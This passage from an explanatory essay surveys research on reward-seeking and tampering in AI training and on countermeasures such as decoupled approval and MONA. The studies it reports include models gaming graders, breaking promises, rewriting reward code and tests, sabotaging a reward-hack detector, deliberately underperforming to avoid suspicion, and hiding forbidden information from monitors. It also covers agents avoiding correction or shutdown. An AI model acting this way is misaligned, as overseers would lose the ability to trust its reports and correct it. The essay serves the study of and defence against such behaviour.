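An earlier version of the test, in which the documents gave only one party's preference, didn't work. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required a certain coding style and adopted it because it concluded that the leadership must endorse the law. The new version blocks this inference by giving two parties conflicting preferences. To check it, the researchers trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please graders, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, each copy's gaps favoured the party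 it had learned to please.

The main experiment used checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks and three neutral choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users and against the leadership. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

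Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In the Broken Promises Coding task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to finish the job. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
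| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader changed the odds of breaking the promise by a factor of 2 for the early checkpoint and nearly 70 for the late one. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often under the first belief as it had before reading any documents. It could evidently keep a promise, but it mostly did so when it thought the grader wanted it to. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

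This is the best evidence so far that training can make a model's behaviour depend on what it thinks its grader wants. It comes from one run of one model, before the safety training that a released product gets, and the strength of the trend varied between sets of tasks. The documents may also have favoured one party in a way nobody noticed. The test doesn't show why a model sides with its grader. The checkpoints also came from ordinary training before release, not from continual learning.

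A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had independently trained to hack its rewards also shifted further towards the grader, by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. A version of another open model, Kimi K2.5, had learned the hacking less thoroughly and shifted much less.

But vigji could not reproduce the o3 trend in Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. This result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics always makes models care about their graders. It doesn't refute the original finding, because it comes from a project for a training course and concerns a different model.

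### Why a trait spreads

Explaining why grader-following grows in some runs requires knowing what makes any trait more common during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for this, Trait Selection Decomposition, which expresses the pressures on a trait as measurable quantities. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. They hope to measure which traits training favours instead of arguing about which it "should" favour, and to find the pressures behind harmful traits early enough to remove them.

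A much simpler model than theirs shows what such a pressure looks like. Suppose a share $p$ of the office assistant's attempts have some trait, and these attempts earn $\bar r_1$ on average while the rest earn $\bar r_0$. If each update makes an attempt more or less likely in proportion to its reward, a small update of size $\eta$ changes the share by about

$$\Delta p \approx \eta\, p(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

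The trait spreads when attempts that have it earn more reward than attempts that don't. A rare trait spreads slowly at first, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is about 250 times smaller at $p = 0.001$ than at $p = 0.5$.

The formula compares averages, so a trait can be associated with higher reward without causing it. If the assistant mostly thinks about its grader while checking its work carefully, and the checking raises reward, both will become more common. A rise in thoughts about the grader is therefore weak evidence that those thoughts increase reward. Real networks add a further complication, because an update on one task also changes behaviour on others.

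Apollo's framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Suppose, for example, that training lasts 1,000 updates. One habit, adding a phrase that the sales team likes, suits only one kind of task, and each update on that kind of task raises its odds relative to plain honest work by 2%. Working out what the grader rewards gains only 1% per update, but it gains on every task. It starts out a thousand times rarer than the habit.

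If all 1,000 updates come from one kind of task, a habit specific to that task ends up about 19 million times as common as the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. If the updates are split evenly across ten kinds of task, each habit gets only 100 updates, and the general strategy ends up about three times as common as any one of them. This assumes that the general strategy carries over perfectly from task to task, which is generous to that strategy.

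*Physics of RL*, which explored the same idea earlier, found in a toy model that the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is before training, the more varied training has to be for that reasoning to take over. The boundary is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. The starting probability may therefore matter less than it seems, because enough variety can make up for it. Differences in training variety might explain why o3 and Olmo 3 gave different results, but neither experiment tested this.

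The prediction is worrying for an assistant that learns from a whole company's work, because its tasks are far more varied than ten kinds of coding exercise, and what they have in common is that somebody rates the result.

### From cheating to sabotage

A model that learns to cheat on some tasks may also misbehave on tasks that never rewarded cheating. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024), an early Anthropic study, trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from agreeing with users' political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. A final task gave the model access to the code that computed its reward. The model had not been trained to edit this code, but it rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit.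 A comparison model that had not trained on these tasks never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials.

The tampering rate was about one in 730, and the experimenters had designed every task to be gameable. But if a system keeps learning, even a rare behaviour can be reinforced once it occurs and is rewarded. At this rate, an assistant that handled a few thousand similarly gameable jobs a day would try tampering several times a day. Retraining the model to behave well on the earlier tasks made tampering less frequent but didn't eliminate it.

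*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, Anthropic, November 2025) describes a model first trained on documents about ways to cheat, such as making the test program quit early with a signal that means success. The model then went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those tricks worked, taken from Anthropic's real training of Claude models. As it learned to cheat, its scores worsened on every test of broader misbehaviour. It reasoned about faking good values in half of its answers to a question about its goals. When the researchers asked it to help build a detector for reward hacking, it tried to weaken the detector in 12% of attempts.

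These effects are larger than in the 2024 study, and the tasks are more realistic. But the researchers made cheating easier to learn by supplying the documents and choosing vulnerable tasks, so the results don't show how often ordinary training produces such effects. Both studies trained models before release, with no users.

Standard safety training afterwards made the model behave well in chat-like conversations, which resembled that training, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still cheated on nearly every task, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Permission probably helps because a model that cheats against instructions also learns that it is the sort of AI that breaks rules.

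That remedy only works if training and use are separate, because developers give permission in training and withdraw it before release. An assistant that learns from real jobs would receive the permission while doing those jobs, unless the company changed the instructions later, when it computed the update. Other methods try to control where a network stores what it learns. Gradient routing, for example, confines a lesson to a chosen part of the network.

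### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use programs to check it for signs of cheating. Sometimes the signs are obvious. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

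A model's actions can also show that it is pursuing the grader. On some tests, o3 checkpoints searched for or opened the grading program in up to a third of attempts. When the independent evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about a task's hidden tests.

An assistant that learns from user ratings might become less open. Suppose users can read the assistant's reasoning as well as its drafts. One user reads in the reasoning "no receipt attached, so I'll enter 'receipt seen'" and gives a thumbs-down. Another gets the same false entry with no explanation, doesn't notice the error and gives a thumbs-up. After enough such ratings, the assistant could learn to leave the explanation out.

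Even without such ratings, written reasoning is an incomplete record. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned their grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39–42%, so they must sometimes have done so without mentioning it. The paper also cites Anthropic's measurements of activity inside its models. A monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the instructions nor the model's reasoning referred to one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader lowered the reward the model earned in training, which suggests the model was using that representation.

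A model can show these signs of awareness without trying to deceive its grader. One case reported for Claude Mythos, from a single transcript, looks more deliberate. The model had gained access to the correct answers without permission, and it submitted a worse solution on purpose because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model plainly had some idea of what an overseer would look for.

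Cases have also occurred outside published experiments. According to OpenAI, several of its agents changed evaluation settings on the company's own research computers in July 2026. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes today's score-chasing, such as writing code to fit particular tests or playing down problems, as "still somewhat incoherent", but adds that it increasingly resembles a motivation to do well in training and evaluations. That seems fair, given evidence that models chase scores in many settings but rarely follow a plan for long.

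### Strategies that training never finds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) present contrasting evidence in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They adapted small grid games, which DeepMind researchers designed in 2017 to test AI safety, so that language models could play them as text. Each game gives the agent an observed reward, and some also have a hidden score that reflects what the designers wanted. The models got no description of the goal.

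Four models played without any training on the grids, and several gained observed reward in ways that lowered their hidden score. In one grid, taking a shortcut loses points only while a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28 points by the observed reward and 13 by the hidden score, which counts the shortcut as a violation every time. All four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. A model pursuing its grader would have taken it only when the supervisor was absent, so the gap between the two scores does not show that GPT-5-mini was adjusting its behavior to avoid being caught.

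Another grid rewards a boat for crossing arrows around a circular track. GPT-5-mini stepped onto an arrow and back again, and kept doing so even after noting in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. This was not what the designers intended, and it earned only about 9 points of observed reward, compared with about 24 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed proper laps. The behavior is therefore hard to explain as deliberate reward-seeking.

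Good scores could also be misleading. On a grid that tests whether agents resist being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it mistook the off switch for an object to collect. It walked into the switch and, when the episode ended, concluded that it had collected the object.

Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. The observed reward rose, but the hidden score stayed the same or got worse. The models were already competent enough to find a strategy that raised the observed reward, and they settled on it before they found the safer one. Assigning credit to individual actions more precisely didn't solve this, nor did prompts that encouraged exploration or a training setting that keeps a model's choices more random.

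In these grids, the undiscovered strategy was the safe one, but the same mechanism could keep a model from discovering a break-in that would earn more reward than honest work. This supports Turner's objection that a rewarding strategy may never enter the training data. Manipulation doesn't face this obstacle when each small step increases reward, as Williams and colleagues' chatbots showed.

### When training doesn't stop

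None of these experiments studied a product that kept learning from its users. Applying their results to such a product takes some guesswork, and the guesses don't all support the same conclusion.

The lock-in result probably weakens with time in an office. The grids never change, so a model that has settled on a strategy there has little incentive to change it. In an office, a new manager or an update to the ratings program can lower the reward for an old habit. The assistant may then try other habits, including harmful ones it never tried while the old one worked. Shared notes make this more likely. However, an assistant that gets good ratings for honest work may stay honest for years. Its earliest habits would then matter a great deal, and the company would do well to watch the first weeks of learning most closely.

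The o3 result suggests a more persistent problem. If grader-following grows for as long as reinforcement learning continues, it stops growing in an ordinary product at release but keeps growing in a product that continues to learn. Nobody knows whether the trend levels off. It may also differ when the reward comes from people, since o3's later checkpoints were trained on tasks with automatic graders.

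Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking both during training and after deployment, which happen at the same time for a continual learner. Each check with their method requires training two copies of the current model on about 20 million tokens of documents. A company that released a new version every five hours and ran the check weekly would release more than 30 versions between checks. The check would also need a new design for products that learn from user ratings, because it tests cases where the grader and users favor different behavior, and in these products the users are the graders. The new version would need to test cases where what users want differs from what they rate highly, such as when they want a report that discloses its gaps but give higher ratings to one that sounds certain.

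Continual learning also changes what a model can correctly believe about its own situation. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that, in routine tests, the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might alter later versions of itself. It did so unprompted, in tests that mentioned neither training nor future models. In some cases it considered that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later. Højmark and Newman call this *update-aware reasoning* and point out that a model would need it to protect its goals.

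In the reported examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to think it was protecting goals its developers shared. An assistant that avoids a shortcut because the habit might stick is behaving rather well, but the same ability would work equally well to protect a goal the developers don't share. A model that expects its work to change its future behaviour is usually wrong if it is a frozen product, but it is right if it learns from every rated draft. A model that learns this way can also test its predictions by seeing which of its habits survive, if it keeps notes or can remember earlier versions.

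## Objectives that remove the incentive to tamper

Another approach is to change what the system is trained to maximise, so that it gains nothing even if it tampers successfully. Monitors and penalties are meant to make the reward for tampering harder to get, but they don't remove it. Removing it also gives the system less reason to deceive its overseers.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

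A standard agent adds up the rewards it expects to receive, and whichever reward function is running at the time calculates each one. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, an agent choosing an action at step $k$ of a task with $m$ steps maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta^R_t)$$

*Current-reward-function optimisation* changes one subscript:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta^R_k)$$

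The agent still predicts future states, but it scores all of them with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed theoretical agents that could rewrite their own code.

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the initial reward function wrongly gives +1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. With two rocks and one diamond, the two objectives rank the agent's options differently.

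| What the agent does | Reward received per step | Reward by the initial function |
|---|---|---|
| Brings in the rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Flips the diamond value and brings in everything | 3 | 1 |
| Visits the user, then brings in the diamond | 1 | −1 |

A standard agent flips the diamond value because it will then receive 3 points per step. A current-reward agent leaves the value alone because the initial function would still penalize it for the diamond. A current-reward office assistant would likewise use the unaltered ratings program to judge a plan to alter it. During the 50-step break-in, the assistant would forgo 30 points from honest work, and it would never make them up because the change wouldn't improve its drafts.

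### Accepting correction

As the last row of the table shows, the agent also protects its reward function from legitimate correction, which is a side effect of protecting it from tampering. Judged by the initial function, meeting the user lowers the reward from 2 points per step to −1, so an agent that foresees this will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues call this agent *TI-considering* (TI stands for time inconsistency) because it takes into account that its later self may have a different goal. With human preferences, the result is the reward lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe.

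A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its current function would govern all its later actions. The direct route to the rocks passes through the user's square, and the agent doesn't avoid it because its plan ignores any effect the user might have on its goal. When it steps on the square, the function changes. At the next step, it plans again with the corrected function and fetches the diamond. It doesn't touch the value squares either.

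This agent neither resists nor seeks correction. If the shortest route missed the user, it would take that route and go on collecting rocks. It may also waste effort, for example by bringing in rocks it later has to remove. The TI-considering agent has the advantage of guarding its function against accidents, but openness to correction matters more for a product that is supposed to learn from its users.

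Both results require the reward function to affect the world only through the agent's own actions. If colleagues could read the assistant's reward function and cooperated more when they liked it, the assistant would have a reason to change it to win their cooperation.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers another way to stop an agent from resisting correction. The agent gets the option of refusing any update to its goal at no cost, so it gains nothing from a costly scheme to block updates. Its reward for an action is then the value the action would have if it refused updates, whether or not it actually refuses them, plus a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting:

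$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[i = 1]$$

Here $a_0$ is the action with refusal, $a_1$ is the same action with acceptance, and $Q$ is the predicted long-run value under the original goal. In Hudson's example, an agent crosses a tile that may trigger a request to shut down, and a detour leads to a button that disables such requests. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 with refusal and the detour is worth 9. The new objective gives $10 + \delta$ for taking the direct route and accepting the request, which is the highest value available.

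Hudson proves that this transformation works without loss of performance for goals that do not include staying unchanged as an end in itself. In small grid environments, the transformed agents behaved as intended. Prompting language models with instructions based on the same idea also made them much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could have them shut down, although this experiment did not test training. The transformation preserves the rest of the original goal, including its faults, so an assistant whose goal was high ratings would accept corrections but still flatter its users.

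None of these objectives stops an agent from faking the *input* to its reward function, for example by covering its view with pictures of diamonds. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring the agent's beliefs about the goal area instead of its camera image. An agent that has taped up a fake diamond can still correctly believe that no diamond is there. But the reward function must read those beliefs correctly, or the agent can gain from beliefs that the function misreads.

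### Filtering what the agent learns from

Current-reward-function optimisation is easiest to apply to an agent that plans explicitly. Most trained systems instead learn from whatever rewards they receive. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adapts the idea to these systems by filtering the experience they learn from.

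When a reward differs noticeably from what the agent's reward model predicted, the program makes two temporary copies of the agent. It trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without it. It then estimates how well each copy would perform, using the reward model and value estimates that the agent has now. The agent keeps the experience only if

$$\hat{J}(\text{trained with it}) \ge \hat{J}(\text{trained without it})$$

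In a version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10. A copy of the agent trained on that +10 starts pushing rocks. The current reward model still scores rocks at −1, so the filter discards the experience. Across four grids and three simulated robots, the filtered agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Training the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

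The filter needs some initial experience that contains no hacking. Without it, agents in one grid hacked as much as ordinary learners, but 300 steps of practice in a safe version of the grid prevented this. If the reward model already rewards the wrong thing, the filter will preserve that error. Freezing the reward model worked as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so the filter mattered mainly where the reward model contained errors.

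Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the estimate $\hat{J}$ is always within $\epsilon$ of the true value, the filter rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than $2\epsilon$. A system that never stops learning could still accept a thousand experiences that each do less damage than this, and the reward model would then train on them. A version of the filter that looked only one update ahead did not reliably prevent hacking, because by the time the policy changed, the agent's estimates already favoured the new behaviour. An assistant that influenced its users over months might change its standards in equally small steps.

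### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that can influence every channel through which people give it feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the feedback on an action arrives after the agent takes it, so the action can corrupt its own feedback. The paper proposes collecting feedback on a different action from the one the agent takes.

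1. In state $s$, the agent draws an action $a$ from its policy and carries it out.
2. It draws a second action, the query $k$, from the same policy in the same state. The two draws are independent, and the agent doesn't carry out $k$.
3. The overseer gives a score $\delta(s,k)$ for how good it would be to take $k$, including its later consequences.
4. The agent receives a possibly corrupted score $\tilde d$, because $a$ may have affected the overseer or the equipment.
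5. The update changes the probability of $k$ according to that score, and gives $a$ no credit:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\;\tilde d$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights, and $\alpha$ sets its size. If $k$ always equaled $a$, this would be an ordinary policy-gradient method.

Suppose that corruption adds the same amount to the score of every query. The amount $c_{s'}$ depends on the state $s'$ that $a$ has produced but not on $k$, so $\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$. Because the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently, the average update, leaving out $\alpha$, splits into two parts:

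$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all possible queries must add up to 1, so raising some lowers others, and only the honest scores remain. The same algebra cancelled the inherited points in Carlsmith's example of the agent that could give 10 points to its successor.

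Suppose the office assistant can either write a draft, which its overseer scores at 1, or break into the ratings program, which the overseer scores at 0. A break-in adds 10 to the next score.

| What the assistant did | Score for the query "write the draft" | Score for the query "break in" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the draft | 1 | 0 |
| Broke in | 11 | 10 |

An ordinary learner receives a reward of 1 for writing the draft and 10 for breaking in, so it learns to break in. With decoupled approval and a policy that picks each action half the time, approval averages 6 when the query is about the draft and 5 when it is about the break-in. The draft stays 1 point ahead however much the break-in adds, even if the overseer doesn't notice the tampering. A larger addition does make learning noisier.

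### Tampering with blocks in REALab

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) presents a simulated 3D world for testing whether agents tamper with their feedback. Most simulations deliver rewards through a channel that the agent can't tamper with. In REALab, the distance between two blocks represents the feedback, and the agent can push the blocks or carry them away. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading too.

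The main task was to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a locked door was worth 10, and collecting it ended the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10 points.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
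| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards it could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with ordinary rewards went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples. The agent that could not tamper with its rewards had nothing to gain from moving blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental. The policy-gradient agent with decoupled approval matched that figure.

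Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval of single steps, which cut tampering from 78% to 18% in the policy-gradient version. Without decoupling, these agents still tampered when they came across an opportunity. They gathered apples until they were close to a block, then picked it up. An office assistant encounters the people who give it feedback all day, so the further reduction from decoupling may matter more there than in REALab.

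The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. When Uesato and colleagues tested the detector on a tampering agent that hadn't trained against it, it caught every episode with tampering. An agent that did train against it learned to alternate between the blocks and move each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results come from only two training runs per agent. In a broader test on 1,000 randomly generated small environments, the policy-gradient agent with decoupled approval reached at least 80% of its overseer's score in all of them, compared with 35% for the agent without decoupling. In both tests, however, the overseer was a program that had learned from the true rewards and could judge an action that nobody had taken, whereas an office manager would have to imagine the outcome.

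### Learning from the same people for months

The proof assumes that tampering raises all scores equally. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions, which they call *self-aggrandizing actions*, specifically raise their own feedback. Flattery could be one if a flattered user comes to prefer flattery to plain drafts.

Suppose an overseer would normally score a plain draft 1 point above a flattering one, but scores flattery 3 points higher while being flattered. An ordinary learner would always reinforce flattery. With decoupled approval, the assistant's action is independent of the query, so if the assistant flatters with probability $p$, queries about flattery get an average boost of $3p$. Training favours flattery only if $3p > 1$, meaning the assistant already flatters more than a third of the time. Decoupling therefore still helps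 if flattery starts out rare, and Uesato and colleagues expect that some guarantee of this kind can be proved.

Lasting influence removes much of that protection. Suppose each flattering message raises the user's score for flattery by only 0.1, but the effect fades by just 0.1% with each later message. The boost then builds up to about

$$\frac{0.1\,p}{0.001} = 100p$$

and exceeds the 1-point advantage of plain drafts once the assistant flatters in more than 1% of its messages. Independent sampling can't prevent this, because the user's tastes already reflect months of earlier messages. The update gives flattery no credit for having changed the user. It reinforces flattery because the changed user now prefers it. The company could put the queries to people who don't use the assistant, but they would know less about what the user needed.

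*Path-specific objectives* address influence on people more directly. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), the designer marks part of the world as *delicate*, meaning the agent should not use it as a means to an end. In the paper's simplest example, a person blocks a short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The modified agent evaluates its plans as if the person would stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way round.

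If the designer marked users' standards as delicate, the assistant would value its plans as if its actions would not change those standards. The designer would need a model of what the standards are and how they affect ratings. The objective also doesn't prevent accidents. When the modified agent sometimes acted at random, it occasionally pushed the person by mistake and then used the short path. Similarly, an assistant that accidentally made its users lenient might then take advantage of their leniency.

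Pooling feedback over time causes a subtler problem, because the action and the query are independent only for a given version of the policy. Suppose one version of the assistant breaks into the ratings program 90% of the time and the next version 10% of the time, with the same scores as before.

| Version | Average score for "write the draft" | Average score for "break in" |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks in 90% of the time | 10 | 9 |
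| Breaks in 10% of the time | 2 | 1 |
| Both, with their queries pooled | 2.8 | 8.2 |

The draft wins by 1 point within each version, but the break-in appears far better in the pooled data because most queries about breaking in come from the version that inflated its scores, while most queries about drafts come from the other. Uesato and colleagues found this effect in their Q-learning method, which carries its estimates over from one version of the policy to the next. In a two-action test, the method favoured the right action at least 80% of the time in only 15 of 100 runs. Giving more weight to rarely asked queries raised that to 98 runs. A company that retrains on several weeks of ratings would need either a similar correction or to compare only scores collected under the same version.

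### Tests on language models

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested a simpler kind of decoupling. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own answers. In one condition, the model's grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an external measure of accuracy.

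When Llama's grades set its reward for summarising news articles, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. The gap between grade and accuracy was about 0.92, compared with 0.55 when the grades didn't affect the reward. Part of that 0.55 gap may come from the accuracy measure, which counts words shared with a reference summary and can score a good summary low. On arithmetic and classifying film reviews, where the right answer is clear, models whose grades didn't affect the reward barely inflated them.

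This supports removing a model's control over its reward, but it doesn't test decoupled approval, because the model couldn't influence the external measure. Africa and Ting also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it.

In *RLHS*, raters saw a simulated outcome of each purchase before judging the chatbot. This setup is closer to the case of a user whose judgement the model can influence. The simulation can run without the conversation as input, so the chatbot's claims needn't affect the simulated outcome, even if the chatbot's own model produces it. The method also worked for restaurant recommendations and course advice, and in a study with real people it improved their satisfaction and the value they actually received.

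Decoupled approval appears to be untested on language models that keep learning from the same users, the setting where its main assumption is most doubtful.

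## Safeguards that limit how far ahead a system is trained to look

The office assistant gains from breaking into the ratings program only if training credits the break-in with later rewards. Each of the 50 steps of the break-in earns 0, while a step of honest work earns 0.6. If updates depend only on the current step's reward, training discourages the break-in from its first step, however large the later rewards would be.

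But the same rule would discourage the assistant from tidying the shared folders, which loses 5 points now and gains 1 on every later step. A myopic assistant therefore needs another source of foresight, and the main proposals use an overseer's judgement.

### From approval to MONA

In 2014 Paul Christiano suggested that an AI could choose each action by predicting how highly its overseer would rate it after careful thought. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* states the rule formally as choosing the action $a$ with the highest $V(a)$, where $V(a)$ is how good the operator would consider $a$ on reflection. An *approval-directed agent* playing chess makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. However, an approval-directed agent's failures should be milder. If a bored overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent does mediocre work rather than skillfully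 pursuing a badly specified goal.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In state $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a$ that maximises

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big]$$

while MONA favours the action that maximises

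$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. The formula no longer includes the sum of later rewards. Overseers may take as long as they like to make the estimate and may ask the agent to explain itself, but they may not base the estimate on the action's actual consequences.

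Suppose a manager forecasts that tidier folders will be worth 20 points over the coming months. Tidying then scores $-5 + 20 = 15$, and the assistant learns to do it. Now suppose the assistant instead asks for the password to the ratings database. The manager may not recognise this as the start of a break-in, but if she can't see how the password would help with anyone's email, she gives no approval, and honest work scores higher. MONA therefore requires only that overseers avoid mistaking the early steps of tampering for useful work, even if they don't recognise them as tampering.

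Feedback on individual steps doesn't prevent reward hacking by itself. Developers who use *process supervision* often reward each step of a task but still train on the sum of the rewards, so a step can earn credit for making it easier to score well on later steps. In the main MONA experiments, the ordinary learner received the same rewards for each step as the MONA learner but still learned to cheat.

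### Three tests

Two of the tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In the coding test, the model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. Another model scored the test cases for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem, and the program's reward depended on how many of those test cases it passed.

In the loan test, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

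The third test used a small grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera's view, it can push in a second box and collect the reward twice.

| Test | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Test cases that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass | Better test cases and programs | Lower measured reward, but better results on separate tests |
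| Loans | Rewrites that secretly conveyed nationality, and near-perfect decisions | Decisions that ignored nationality | About 70% correct instead of nearly 100% |
| Camera grid | Blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes | Pushing in one box | One reward instead of two |

The ordinary loan model hid nationality in its tone. Given two applications that differed only in nationality, it described the Welsh applicant's finances favourably and the English applicant's with suspicion. When the researchers switched the nationalities, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. In one run they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject, so the penalty for mentioning it may not have taught the model to hide it.

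The coding result is harder to interpret. In the podcast interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Filan asked why the MONA model didn't write trivial test cases too, since these can also be correct. Lindner, who worked on MONA, answered that the scoring model probably had a slight preference for thorough test cases, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team never tried a reward for correctness alone. MONA removed the incentive to write easy test cases, but something else had to favour good ones, such as the scoring model's slight preference or the trained model's existing habits.

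In the camera grid, the researchers varied how many steps of reward the agent optimised. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera. When they added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job, but even with large errors, it did the job well at some horizons without blocking the camera. They also started one run with an agent that already blocked the camera, and training with MONA stopped it from doing so. This matters for products that keep learning, because a company may adopt the safeguard only after something has gone wrong.

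### Keeping results out of the approval

MONA's protection disappears if approval depends on results. In a variant of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the loan decision and used the outcome as approval for the agent's rewrite. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it learned to write in a tone that swayed the frozen model, and nationality affected the decisions again.

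In their view, approval is safest when the overseer judges whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the job personally, which rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. But they expect it will often be better to judge how useful the action would be if the agent carried on. Relying on a prediction market would be riskier, because traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high reward, and an overseer who trusted the price would then reward a trick without understanding it. In the extreme case, the overseer plays out the whole task and uses the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

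This advice can be reconciled with *RLHS*, where raters judged a chatbot's shopping advice more accurately after seeing a simulated outcome. Seeing the outcome exposes a one-step deception, such as a false claim about a television. But outcomes become unreliable evidence when the agent has had several steps in which to influence how they look.

An overseer can also be misled when forecasting where an action will lead. Filan raised an objection from Richard Ngo with Lindner, in which an AI writes the first paragraph of a book and the overseer approves it after imagining enjoying the finished book, which will actually be propaganda for AI. Filan pointed out that MONA fails when the overseer foresees the later reward but not the bad way of getting it, and is safe when the overseer foresees both or doesn't foresee the reward. Lindner agreed, but thought the failure case was unlikely when a person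 simply thinks an action through.

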